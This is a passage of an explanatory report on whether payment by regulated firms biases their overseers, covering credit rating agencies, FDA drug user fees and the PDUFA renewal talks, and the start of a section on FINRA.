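Herpfer and Maturana's study is good evidence that agencies protect paying clients, but it includes no agencies with another source of income. An agency might hesitate to downgrade a borrower because the downgrade would itself weaken the borrower, whoever paid for the rating. Herpfer and Maturana argue against this explanation partly by looking at upgrades, which carry no such danger. Agencies were somewhat more likely to upgrade a borrower if the upgrade would save it money, but the result was statistically significant only in some versions of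 the test.

Some investors take the conflict of interest into account. The banks that made the original loans charged a spread over the benchmark rate that was about 6 percent higher when the contract's average downgrade cost was one standard deviation higher. In principle, such a contract protects the lender better, because the interest rate rises more if the borrower weakens. The banks apparently expected the agencies to be slow to downgrade borrowers and trigger the increase.

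Investors who later bought these loans from the banks seem to have been less careful. In resale, the extra yield on the most conflicted loans began to shrink about a year after the loans were made. Banks also sold these loans sooner. The third of loans with the lowest downgrade costs took about 470 days to reach the market, while the rest took about 200. Only 75 loans had usable resale prices, so this part of the study is mostly descriptive. If the pattern holds generally, the investors who know most about the conflict pass much of its cost to those who know less, and have little reason to police the agencies.

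S&P's 2015 settlement with the government had no visible effect on these loans. Agencies remained as reluctant as before to make expensive downgrades, and Herpfer and Maturana found no change after the 2008 crisis either. Their data end in December 2016, less than two years after S&P settled and before Moody's did, so they could miss a later improvement. In 2022, the SEC alleged that catering to issuers had returned as the market for mortgage securities recovered.

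### Did Fitch make its rivals more lenient?

If payment biases ratings because issuers can take their business to another agency, a stronger competitor should make the bias worse. Becker and Milbourn tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), using the growth of Fitch in a market that Moody's and S&P had long dominated. The quality of Moody's and S&P's ratings declined in the industries where Fitch grew faster.

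Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed this explanation. Fitch did not pick its industries at random, and the same features of an industry could have both attracted Fitch and raised ratings. Once they controlled for such differences, they found no evidence that competition from Fitch had inflated ratings. The effect of competition on ordinary corporate bonds is therefore unsettled. For structured products, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that agencies went further beyond their models when they faced competition. If competition does affect structured products more, the reason could be that their complexity leaves analysts more room for judgment.

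### Evidence in the agencies' defence

Even in the crisis, ratings gave investors some information about the relative risk of mortgage securities and CDOs. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), which defends the issuer-pays model, found that those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years than those with lower ratings.

An agency can rank bonds in the right order and still inflate its ratings heavily. If it raised every rating by three notches, the ranking would stay the same, but a pension fund that bought AAA bonds would be taking much more risk than it thought.

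*Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards* finds that standards for investment-grade corporate ratings tightened by 1.3 notches between 2002 and 2007, and those for speculative grades by about one notch. The agencies were thus becoming stricter with ordinary companies, which also paid for their ratings, in the same years that one agency was approving oversized AAA tranches. Issuer payment may create a temptation to inflate ratings everywhere, but its effect evidently depends on the product.

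Raters paid by investors may have biases of their own. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency that built its business on investor subscriptions, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Such upgrades would suit investors whose capital requirements depend on ratings. But the same pattern could arise if Egan-Jones sincerely thought the market was too pessimistic about those bonds.

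Xia (2014) found that investor-paid ratings can discipline the agencies that issuers pay. This may be a more realistic role for investor-paid ratings than replacing the large agencies, given the problem of free riding.

### What regulators changed

American reforms mostly let issuers keep paying for ratings and tried to limit what agencies could do in return. A 2009 amendment to the SEC's rules forbids an agency from rating a product that it or an affiliate helped design. Baghai and Becker doubt that this changes much, because forbidden advice is difficult to distinguish from ordinary feedback during a rating. The SEC accepted that issuers would use such feedback to adjust their products, because cutting it off would make the rating process less transparent.

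Another rule from 2009 requires the issuer of a structured product to give other qualified agencies access to the information it gives the agency it pays, which made it easier for agencies to rate these products without being hired. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led to SEC rules in 2014 that keep sales staff out of rating decisions and require agencies to review the past work of analysts who leave to join an issuer. SEC rules also bar an agency from rating a client that supplied 10 percent or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year.

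The European Union introduced registration for rating agencies in 2009 and barred them from advising the companies they rate on matters such as their structure or assets. Its markets authority, ESMA, took over direct supervision in 2011. Rules adopted in 2013 go further than the American ones in limiting issuers' choice of agency. Issuers of structured products must get ratings from at least two agencies, and they must generally change agency after four years for some products that repackage existing securitizations. Issuers still choose which agencies to hire, so the two-agency requirement reduces shopping for favorable ratings but doesn't end it.

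The most ambitious American proposal would have stopped issuers from choosing which agency first rated a structured product. In May 2010 the Senate approved an amendment from Al Franken, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, under which a board would assign that agency. Issuers would still have paid for the rating, but they could no longer have rewarded a lenient agency with the next deal. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead told the SEC to study the idea before deciding whether to act. SEC staff published the study in December 2012, and the commission held a public discussion in May 2013, but it never adopted the system.

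Assignment would have directly addressed ratings shopping and removed much of the reason to inflate a first rating. It would not have addressed the slow corporate downgrades that Herpfer and Maturana found, because it covered only structured products. It also left open how the board should judge which agencies deserved more work. In 2026 most issuers in the United States and the European Union still choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

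## How do drug companies and the FDA negotiate the fees that pay for drug review?

A company that wants to sell a new prescription drug in the United States must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective, and it often pays the FDA a fee to review the evidence. The company can't take a weak application to a more lenient agency, as a bond issuer can when it chooses a rating agency. The law that lets the FDA charge these fees expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms of each renewal with the industry's trade associations. The industry as a whole therefore has some control over the FDA's income, although a single company has almost none.

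### Why companies pay

In the early 1990s the FDA had a backlog of overdue applications and too few reviewers to clear it. Reviews took more than 29 months on average, according to *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that strongly supports the fees. Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), under which companies would pay for more reviewers and the FDA would accept performance goals, mainly deadlines.

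Companies pay an application fee when they submit a drug for review and an annual program fee for approved products. For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the application fee is $4,600,753 with clinical data and half that without, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The program fee is $416,857.

The FDA sets fee rates to meet a revenue target. It aims to collect 20 percent of the target from application fees and 80 percent from program fees, then divides each part by the number of fees it expects to receive. The target for fiscal 2025 was about $1.48 billion, spread over roughly 69 full application fees and 2,929 program fees, according to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). If fewer companies apply, each one pays more. Between renewals, the fees work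 much like a mandatory levy because neither fee depends on whether the FDA approves the drug, and a company that withheld an application to punish the FDA would mostly raise the rate for other applicants.

Fees paid for 7 percent of the FDA's drug review program in 1993 and 78 percent in 2024. The agency as a whole, which also regulates food and medical devices, among other things, depends less on fees. User fees of all kinds provide about half of its budget, according to *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins* (Eglovitch, 2025).

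By law, the FDA may use the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of non-fee money on drug review. That minimum is based on the agency's 1997 spending and adjusted for inflation. It keeps Congress from replacing its own funding with the fees, but it doesn't require Congress to match their growth. Between 1993 and 2024, total spending on the program rose from about $135 million to $1.78 billion. Taxpayer funding roughly tripled, from about $126 million to $390 million, while spending from company fees grew from about $9 million to $1.39 billion.

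### From public meeting to act of Congress

Members of Congress usually work out the details of a federal program themselves. For PDUFA, as AgencyIQ's *Understanding the nuts and bolts of the reauthorization process for PDUFA VIII* points out, the FDA negotiates most of them directly with the companies that pay. The law sets out the procedure, and the current round, for fiscal years 2028 to 2032, has followed it this way:

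1. The FDA asked for public comments and held an opening public meeting on July 14, 2025.
2. FDA officials and trade associations negotiated in closed sessions from November 2025 to May 2026.
3. During the same months, the FDA held separate consultations with patient and consumer groups, which the law requires at least monthly.
4. The FDA had to publish minutes of each negotiating session within 30 days, including any substantive proposals and significant disagreements.
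5. In August 2026 it published a draft commitment letter, which lists what it will do in return for the fees. It held a second public meeting on September 16 and took written comments until October 16.
6. After considering the comments, the FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027.
7. Congress must pass a new law by September 30, 2027, or the FDA loses its authority to collect the fees.

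The industry's main negotiators come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO) and the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), and they bring company employees with them. Minutes of a November 2025 session (FDA, 2025) list people from Vertex, Amgen, Pfizer and Eli Lilly, all of which need the FDA's approval for their drugs. A steering committee planned to meet twice a week, and smaller groups dealt with finance, manufacturing, safety monitoring and the review process. The agreement took 127 sessions, according to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*.

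Patient and consumer groups had seven meetings with the FDA. At the last, in May 2026, they asked whether the agency would publish its proposed changes to the law as well as the commitment letter. The FDA (2026) agreed to consider this but said that doing so would depart from past practice. A letter in the Congressional Record (2022) shows that the previous round's package for Congress included proposed statutory language. The public may therefore have to comment on the deal, and on the FDA's description of the fee changes, without seeing the wording that Congress will receive.

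### What the letter commits the FDA to

The current letter contains 42 goals for timely review. For example, the FDA aims to finish 90 percent of standard reviews of drugs with new active ingredients within 12 months of submission, and 90 percent of priority reviews within 8 months. A review finished on time counts toward the goal whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug. The letter also includes more than 250 other commitments, such as holding public workshops, running pilot projects and writing guidance for companies.

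The FDA keeps collecting its fees even when it misses a goal. It has met most of its review deadlines, but from fiscal 2018 to 2024 it never scheduled more than 80 percent of its most urgent type of meeting with companies on time, against a goal of 90 percent. The industry can raise complaints about missed goals when the fee program is next up for renewal.

The letter leaves the legal standard for approval unchanged and does not guarantee any company a particular decision. The FDA's rule for the talks is "No discussion of policy", and BIO also said at the 2025 public meeting that the negotiations cannot change regulatory policy. But policy is hard to keep out of the talks, because the current letter calls for more than 30 new or revised guidance documents, which describe the evidence the FDA expects from companies. The industry may not choose what the guidance says, but it helps choose which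 subjects the FDA works on first.

### What each side won in 2026

The talks began after the FDA cut its staff in 2025. In February 2026, industry negotiators asked why spending on pay for drug review had risen in 2025 despite the cuts. According to *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026), the FDA attributed the increase to severance, payouts for unused leave, earlier hiring and a 5.2 percent pay rise in 2024. Higher spending generally raises the fees companies pay, but companies also want enough reviewers to meet the deadlines. The August draft would set aside the money needed to restore staffing to its fiscal 2025 level and allow the FDA to use it only to hire and keep drug review staff.

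The biggest dispute was over where companies test their drugs. In November 2025 the FDA proposed lower application fees for companies that run phase 1 trials, usually the first tests in people, in the United States. Companies that ran them abroad would pay more, and pharmaphorum's *FDA could hike user fees for ex-US drug programmes* reported that they would also face extra annual charges. The proposal served the Trump administration's "America First" agenda rather than any need of the review program. Industry negotiators questioned whether it was workable and made a counterproposal in February. By April, a discount of about $2 million for domestic first-in-human trials had replaced a $10 million penalty for overseas ones. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) called the change a "key concession" to the industry.

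Under the August draft, an applicant with data from at least one qualifying US phase 1 trial would pay half the usual application fee. Companies that test only abroad could still end up paying for the discount. For example, if the FDA needs $300 million from 70 applications, the fee without a discount is about $4.3 million. If half of the applicants qualify for the discount and the FDA must raise the same total, the full fee rises to $5.7 million and the discounted fee is $2.9 million. Companies without a qualifying US trial would then pay $1.4 million more because of the discount, which would keep a small part of the penalty that the industry had opposed.

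The industry also wanted the FDA to streamline its review of applications to begin human trials, which might have done more to bring early trials back to the United States. The FDA refused to negotiate this as part of PDUFA, according to *PDUFA VIII*, an analysis from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank. It also rejected a request to shrink its operating reserve to 9 to 11 weeks of funding, having already offered 10 to 12, because low fee collections could coincide with a government shutdown. The FDA also wanted to charge a fee to companies that extend a rare-disease drug to a more common condition. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that the industry asked on March 10 that this fee be half the usual application fee, and the FDA agreed on March 12.

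Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, described the resulting draft as the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than its predecessor and to plan less hiring. It would cut the base revenue for the fees by a net $48.3 million, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), or about 3 percent of the fiscal 2027 base. The deadlines for new drug applications would stay the same. If an inspection finds problems at a factory, the company could meet with the FDA before the decision is due, and the FDA could extend the deadline once, by three months. PhRMA and BIO support the agreement.

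As of December 2026, the package is due to Congress in January. The draft has no effect until Congress acts, and the fee discount and the charge on rare-disease drugs need changes to the law, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains. For now, the FDA works under the terms Congress approved in 2022.

### Leverage or ordinary bargaining?

One reading of this record is that the companies have leverage over their regulator. They had 127 sessions and the patient and consumer groups had seven, though the number of meetings measures access better than influence, and fee formulas take a long time to negotiate. The content of the deal is stronger evidence, because the FDA promises to measure in detail the things that companies care about most, such as deadlines and meetings. According to FDA minutes (2026), participants at a consultation in April 2026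 objected that the proposed agreement had no measures of whether the fees were producing faster and safer drugs for patients. They also objected that independent researchers were excluded from planned meetings between the FDA and industry about Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring the safety of drugs on the market.

Another reading is that the two sides negotiate the terms of a service and leave approval standards alone. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, said in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* that the fee pays for timely reviews and more reviewers but "does not buy yes". The 2026 round mostly fits this reading. The industry won concessions on price, lost on the reserve and on trial applications, and got no shorter deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner when the process began, opened it by calling for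 lower fees, so the agency wasn't simply trying to maximize its income. The demand that companies fought hardest came from the White House's agenda.

The two readings are hardest to separate in the draft's plan to study rejections. An outside contractor would examine first-round reviews and recommend ways to reduce "complete responses", the letters in which the FDA declines to approve an application as submitted. If companies learn sooner what evidence or factory repairs the FDA needs, rejections can fall without any change in standards. But reviewers who know the agency is trying to reduce rejections may be more reluctant to reject an application. At the April meeting, participants asked whether the FDA was aiming for a specific percentage. A numerical target would be much more worrying than a study, because the FDA could meet it by approving weaker drugs.

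The record suggests that industry influences what the FDA works on and how it measures its success, but it contains no sign that companies negotiated a lower standard of evidence in this round. Unchanged deadlines are weak evidence that the industry lacks influence, because the FDA negotiated them with the same industry in earlier rounds.

### What both sides would lose

If the law expired without a replacement, the FDA would lose the main source of money for drug review. Its reserve would cover only 10 to 12 weeks of work, and reviewers might start looking for other jobs before it ran out. The FDA therefore has a strong reason to reach a deal that the industry will support in Congress.

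Companies would also lose if the fees lapsed, because the FDA would have fewer reviewers and make decisions more slowly. For a drug that will earn $365 million a year, a five-day delay costs its maker $5 million in sales, more than the application fee. Trade associations therefore can't credibly threaten to let the fees lapse, but they can still press for better terms because the FDA needs an agreement too. The OCC, the national bank regulator, doesn't face this recurring negotiation, because a standing law lets it set its own charges.

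The deadline also gives power to Congress, which passed the last renewal in September 2022, the month the previous one expired. Lawmakers can attach other changes to a bill that has to pass, including changes to approval standards that the FDA and the companies never discussed. Earlier user-fee laws carried provisions on accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve drugs for serious conditions on early signs that they may work. Kaylin Bower, who founded a patient group for multiple sclerosis, told the July 2025 meeting that patient advocates feared such provisions had weakened the standard of evidence.

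## Have drug user fees made approvals faster, less safe or both?

PDUFA, the 1992 user fee law, paid for more FDA reviewers, came with review deadlines, and made the agency depend on drug companies for part of its income. More reviewers can finish sooner without skipping anything, and they may also catch more problems. A deadline can force a decision while reviewers still have doubts. An agency that needs the companies' money might hesitate to reject their drugs even when it has plenty of time. Only this dependence results from who pays, because Congress could have set the same deadlines and used tax revenue to hire the same reviewers.

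All three changes began together, so comparing drugs approved before and after 1992 can't separate their effects. If reviews got faster and more drugs turned out to be dangerous, the extra staff could account for all of the speed and the deadlines for all of the harm. The FDA also introduced accelerated approval in 1992. The GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) reports that pharmacists dispensed 3.1 billion prescriptions in 2001, up from 1.9 billion in 1992. Rare side effects therefore had more chances to appear.

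### Faster reviews, slower approvals

Between 1993 and 2001, fees helped the FDA increase its drug review staff from about 1,300 to about 2,300 full-time equivalents. Over the same years, the median time to approve a standard drug fell by almost half. Approvals sped up even more for priority drugs, which the FDA expects to improve substantially on existing treatments. Approval times for biologics, such as gene therapies, showed no clear trend, partly because the FDA approves few of them in any year.

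| Year of approval | Standard drugs (median months) | Priority drugs | Biologics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 27 | 21 | 15 |
| 1995 | 18 | 5 | 32 |
| 1998 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| 2001 | 14 | 6 | 22 |

The GAO credits the fees with this improvement because they paid for the reviewers. A 2003 study in the journal *Health Affairs* examined whether it mattered that the money came from companies. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003), the researchers concluded that the fee program itself had not affected approval times and that larger companies had not received special treatment. The study credited the shorter times to additional staff, regardless of who paid for them.

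Not everyone accepted that staffing was the main cause of faster reviews. The economist Mary Olson, writing for the Cato Institute in 2002, noted that there was little evidence that changes in the FDA's budget had affected review speed before the fees were introduced. Two other possible explanations were that the fees gave the agency new rewards and pressures to work faster, or that politicians were using its funding to steer it.

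Deadlines seem to have had a mixed effect on speed. The FDA's goal for most standard reviews tightened from 12 months in 1997 to 10 months in 2002, but the median approval time for standard drugs with new active ingredients rose from about 13 months in 1998 to about 20 months in 2000 and 2001. The FDA can meet a deadline by sending the company a letter that lists what is still wrong, and the clock stops until the company replies. If a first review takes 10 months, the company takes four months to respond, and a second review takes six, both reviews may be on time, but patients have waited 20 months. The share of standard applications approved in the first round fell from 54 percent in 1998 to 37 percent in 2001, and both the FDA and the industry acknowledged to the GAO that the deadlines had led to more rounds of review.

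### Approvals just before a deadline

If deadlines cause mistakes, drugs that the FDA approves just before a deadline should have more safety problems than others. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and counted how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a boxed warning, the most serious warning on a drug's label.

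The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures a few months later. In the corrected data, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had one of these problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter admitted that he and his colleagues had missed four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA had also missed some, and he released his raw data.

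The corrected gap is large, but it is based on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 18 percentage points. The argument over a handful of warnings mattered so much because if four of the 13 drugs did not belong in their group, the near-deadline rate would fall to 10 percent and the gap could easily be chance.

In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues again linked deadlines to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the first study, disputed that result in *Time Enough for Safety*. Both disputes concerned much the same drugs.

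Hard cases may also take longer to review. If the FDA approves the obviously safe drugs early, those still waiting near the deadline will be riskier on average, even if the deadline doesn't make reviewers less careful. Drugs approved soon after a deadline are a better comparison, since they were presumably difficult too. The comparison is still imperfect, because reviewers who missed the deadline may have used the extra weeks to resolve their doubts.

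Joel Lexchin, a drug policy researcher, told Demasi (2022) in *From FDA to MHRA*, an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, that reviewers may have rushed because they feared a missed deadline would jeopardize the FDA's revenue. The FDA keeps its fees when it misses a goal, so that fear would have to be about the next renewal of the fee program. Reviewers might also rush because their managers track deadlines, and they would do that at a taxpayer-funded agency too.

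FDA officials told the GAO that reviewers were giving up training to meet the deadlines. Biologics reviewers spent about 12 days a year on training and professional development, although the agency recommended 20. Preparing for and holding one full meeting with a company could take 125 to 545 hours of staff time.

### Does faster review cause more adverse reactions?

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, compared review speed with reports of serious adverse reactions to drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. She controlled for how widely patients used each drug, how novel it was, how old and ill its users were, and whether it had already been on sale abroad. Drugs that the FDA reviewed faster had more reports of reactions that led to hospitalization or death. Once she accounted for speed, whether a drug came under the fee program made little difference.

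This is one of the few results that separate the effect of industry funding from the effect of faster reviews. It suggests that if the fees did harm, they did it mainly by speeding up reviews. It doesn't quite rule out industry funding as a cause, because companies negotiated for that speed, and controlling for speed also removes any influence they had through the deadlines.

*Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) examined drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002 and found no significant link between review time and serious reactions, but it did find more reactions to novel drugs. Novel drugs often get priority review, so if a study measures novelty poorly, reactions caused by novelty could appear to be caused by faster review.

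Both studies use reports of adverse reactions that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA. Most reactions go unreported, and publicity about a drug can produce a burst of reports without any change in its risk. The two studies reach opposite conclusions from similar data, so they leave the effect of approval speed on safety uncertain.

### Why withdrawals are a poor measure

Some consumer groups feared that faster reviews had led to more withdrawals. The GAO grouped drugs with new active ingredients by year of approval and calculated what share later left the market for safety reasons. The rate rose from 1.56 percent for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 to 5.34 percent for those approved from 1997 to 2000. The later rate was less than one percentage point above the 4.39 percent for drugs approved from 1985 to 1988, before any fees.

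Over longer periods the difference nearly disappears. Of the 193 drugs approved in the eight years before the fees, six (about 3.1 percent) were withdrawn from the market, compared with nine of the 259 (about 3.5 percent) approved in the next eight years. With one fewer withdrawal in the second group, both rates would have been about 3.1 percent. The FDA objected that this was no real increase. The GAO stood by its analysis, but the FDA's argument was stronger. Berndt and colleagues (2005) also found no change in the proportion of drugs withdrawn.

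The GAO's count of drug withdrawals doesn't show that the fees were harmless, because withdrawals are too rare to reveal a moderate effect. They also come late. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999 and left the market in 2004, two years after the GAO published its count. Clinical trials typically include a few thousand people, so they can miss rare side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only a 26 percent chance of producing a single case, but a million users would have about 100.

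Whether a drug stays on the market also depends on the alternatives. Rezulin stayed on sale, despite deaths from liver failure, until the FDA had approved safer drugs with similar benefits. Raxar was withdrawn after relatively few reports because doctors could easily prescribe something else. Seldane was dangerous when patients took it with drugs that its label warned against. None of these withdrawals by itself shows that a reviewer made a mistake.

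Boxed warnings are more common, but they depend on how closely anyone monitors a drug after approval. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings* explains that the FDA can require one on plausible evidence of a serious risk, before anyone has established that the drug causes it. *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA’s drug approval* (Wolfe, 2014) discusses a study that found more new boxed warnings and safety withdrawals after the 1992 law, though the increase in warnings could be due to either less safe drugs or better monitoring.

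The fees may also have affected how well the FDA monitored drugs after approval. Under the first two fee laws, the agency could not spend fee money on many post-approval safety activities. The National Academies found in *The Future of Drug Safety* that the added staff had largely gone toward speeding up reviews, and that limited resources could slow the detection of risks in new drugs. From fiscal 2003, the third law let the FDA spend fees on monitoring new drugs, and the agency planned to spend about $71 million over five years and hire 100 people. The fee program could therefore have led the FDA to miss some problems in the program's first decade and find more in its second, even if the quality of reviews did not change.

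Canadian data are similarly ambiguous. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2 percent of drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 eventually left the market, with no difference between the four five-year periods. Reports of adverse reactions rose by 799 percent between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. The study suggests that reviews may have become less strict, because withdrawals stayed flat as monitoring improved. But if regulators were detecting a larger share of dangerous drugs and the withdrawal rate stayed the same, they may have been approving fewer dangerous drugs. Only the regulator's internal records could show which happened.

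### Life-years gained and lost

Slow review also harms patients by delaying drugs that could help them. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, tried to measure both this harm and the harm from faster review in life-years. They estimated that faster access under the first two fee laws was worth $14 billion to $31 billion, or 140,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 each. Their upper limit on the harm from faster review was about 56,000 life-years, which includes all those lost to nine drugs that the FDA approved and later withdrew.

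On these figures, the benefits outweigh the harm by at least two to one. But $7 billion to $11 billion of the gain is profit for drug companies. Consumers' share equals 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, still more than the estimated loss.

The estimate of harm is less reliable. Philipson and colleagues relied on voluntary reports to the FDA, which implied that Vioxx had killed 1,349 people. In 2005, Graham and colleagues compared patients of the health provider Kaiser Permanente who took Vioxx with those who took similar painkillers. Applied to the whole country, their results imply 38,720 to 61,600 deaths. Philipson and colleagues used a figure of 16.2 years of life lost per death. At that rate, even the lower number of deaths comes to about 627,000 life-years, twice the highest estimate of the benefits. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, dismissed the deaths as the product of a mathematical model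 built on assumptions.

Whether the Vioxx deaths should be counted against the fee program depends on what the FDA would have done without the fees. If a slower review would have led it to reject the drug, the fees caused the loss of far more life-years than they saved. If the FDA would have approved it a year later on the same evidence, and the heart attacks had taken as long to come to light, roughly the same number of people would have died, only later. Nobody has shown which would have happened, and a single popular drug is enough to change whether the fees saved or lost life-years overall.

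### Costs outside drug review

The fees may also have weakened safety oversight in other parts of the FDA. The law required a minimum level of taxpayer spending on drug review, and the agency couldn't tell until the end of the year whether it had met it, so it spent more than required, usually by 3 to 10 percent. It also had to find about $250 million for mandatory pay rises that Congress didn't fund between 1994 and 2001. The FDA found much of this money by cutting staff elsewhere. Between 1992 and 2000, staff outside drug review fell from 7,736 to 6,571 full-time equivalents, and the agency later reported fewer inspections of medical device manufacturers. The GAO warned that the cuts could weaken safety enforcement for food and devices. The studies of drug withdrawals and warnings wouldn't measure any such harm.

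### Have evidence standards fallen?

Fees could also change how much proof the FDA demands. In the 1990s the advocacy group Public Citizen surveyed FDA medical officers, and some reported that approval standards had fallen. The group recommended protecting them from pressure by industry, Congress and senior FDA staff. Medical officers are well placed to notice a change in standards, but those with complaints may be more likely to answer a survey.

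Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022) reviewed three decades of the fee laws, and Demasi cites their work as showing that reliance on fees has contributed to weaker evidence standards. Renewing the laws gave Congress regular occasions to make other changes to drug regulation. But Congress can relax approval standards without any fee, and a history of one agency can't show what Congress would have done if taxpayers had funded all the reviews.

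Accelerated approval, which can rest on a surrogate measure such as a laboratory result, raises a similar problem. In 2021 the FDA used it to approve aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that lowered amyloid protein in the brain, after its advisory committee had voted against approval. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who resigned from the committee in protest, told Demasi that this route explicitly lowers the standard of proof for efficacy. The FDA accepted disputed evidence in this case, but that does not establish that fees were the reason.

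Demasi also bases a claim about the dangers of accelerated approval partly on Carpenter's 2008 study, but that study concerned review deadlines, and most drugs with a deadline never use accelerated approval. The 2021 study *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* used FDA records of review times and later boxed warnings for one class of drugs. It also tests the pace of review, not the source of the FDA's funding.

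### Comparing national regulators

Most leading drug regulators now charge fees, but some depend on them much more than others. Demasi asked six of these regulators about their funding and decisions.

| Regulator | Share of budget from industry | Decisions that approved a new medicine | New drugs approved by expedited routes, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 96% | 94% | 20% |
| European Union | 89% | 88% | 50% |
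| United Kingdom | 86% | 98.5% | 36% |
| Japan | 85% | Not disclosed | 26% |
| United States | 65% | 69% (drugs center), 29% (biologics center) | 68% |
| Canada | 50.5% | 83% | 16% |

The three regulators with the highest fee shares also have the highest approval rates. But only five regulators disclosed an approval rate, and the two rankings would match at least this closely by chance about one time in six (using the drugs center's figure for the United States). The use of expedited approval is almost unrelated to fee share. The United States uses it most, and Australia, which has the highest fee share, uses it less than any other regulator except Canada.

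Approval rates are also hard to compare. A strict regulator can still approve nearly everything it decides on if companies get good advice before they apply or withdraw weak applications before a decision. A fair test would compare how different regulators judged the same drug on the same evidence, though their laws and staff would still differ.

Comparing regulators by the share of their income that comes from fees may be misleading. Courtney Davis, a sociologist at King's College London, told Demasi that the American system is "the worst kind of arrangement" because companies renegotiate its terms and the FDA's goals at each renewal. She would accept a levy on drug companies. On her view, the FDA could be under more pressure at 65 percent than a regulator that gets nearly all its money from charges it doesn't have to negotiate. Australia's regulator similarly defends its 96 percent share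 by pointing out that legislation sets its fees.

Seven specialists in pharmaceutical medicine objected to the investigation *From FDA to MHRA*. Gabbay, Abbas-Hanif, Boyd and colleagues (2022) argued that the British regulator does its job very well, and that needlessly slow or inexpert regulation also kills patients. They cited the regulator's early approval of Covid-19 vaccines. Most of them declared ties to the industry, including consulting firms and drug company pensions, but they agreed that adequate public funding would be better than excessive reliance on fees.

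### Deadlines or dependence?

The evidence suggests but does not prove that review deadlines make approved drugs less safe. Drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems in the corrected data, and there is a plausible explanation for this. If deadlines are the cause, replacing company fees with taxes would not make drugs safer as long as the deadlines stayed the same. Letting reviewers extend a deadline when they find a warning sign late in the review might make drugs safer, even if companies kept paying the fees.

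The evidence about the effects of dependence on industry money is thinner. As the FDA came to rely on fees for most of its spending on drug review, its staff, goals and approval routes changed too. To isolate the effect of who pays, researchers would need an agency that changed its payer but kept the same reviewers and deadlines. Some experiments with other kinds of inspectors have changed only the payer in this way. Such a test could still understate the industry's influence, because the companies that pay the fees also help to negotiate the deadlines.

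## Does FINRA, paid for by brokers, regulate brokers leniently?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization for American brokerage firms, examines those firms, watches the markets for manipulation, fines or bars offenders, and runs the arbitration system for customers' complaints. Like the FDA's drug reviewers, FINRA gets most of its money from the firms it oversees, but unlike drug companies at the FDA, those firms also have seats on its board. If FINRA is lenient, the cause could be its funding, its board or its arbitration rules. Most of the available evidence concerns arbitration.

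### A private regulator that brokers must join

Congress authorized private associations of brokers to police their own members in 1938. Until 1983 a firm could decline to join and be regulated directly by the SEC, but since then nearly every firm that deals with the public has had to join. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Brokers have no rival association to switch to, so a firm can leave FINRA only by giving up brokerage, for example to work only as an investment adviser, regulated by the SEC or a state.

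The SEC must approve almost all of FINRA's rules, and it hears appeals from FINRA's disciplinary decisions. It also has a team that examines FINRA, and the GAO periodically reviews how well the SEC oversees FINRA.

Ten of FINRA's governors come from brokerage firms, according to FINRA (2024). Its by-laws require a larger number of public governors, who may not have material business ties to the industry. The board fills the public seats. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from mid-size firms and three from large ones. Small firms make up about 89 percent of members and large firms about 4 percent, so a large firm's vote counts for far more than a small firm's.

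### Who pays, and how much

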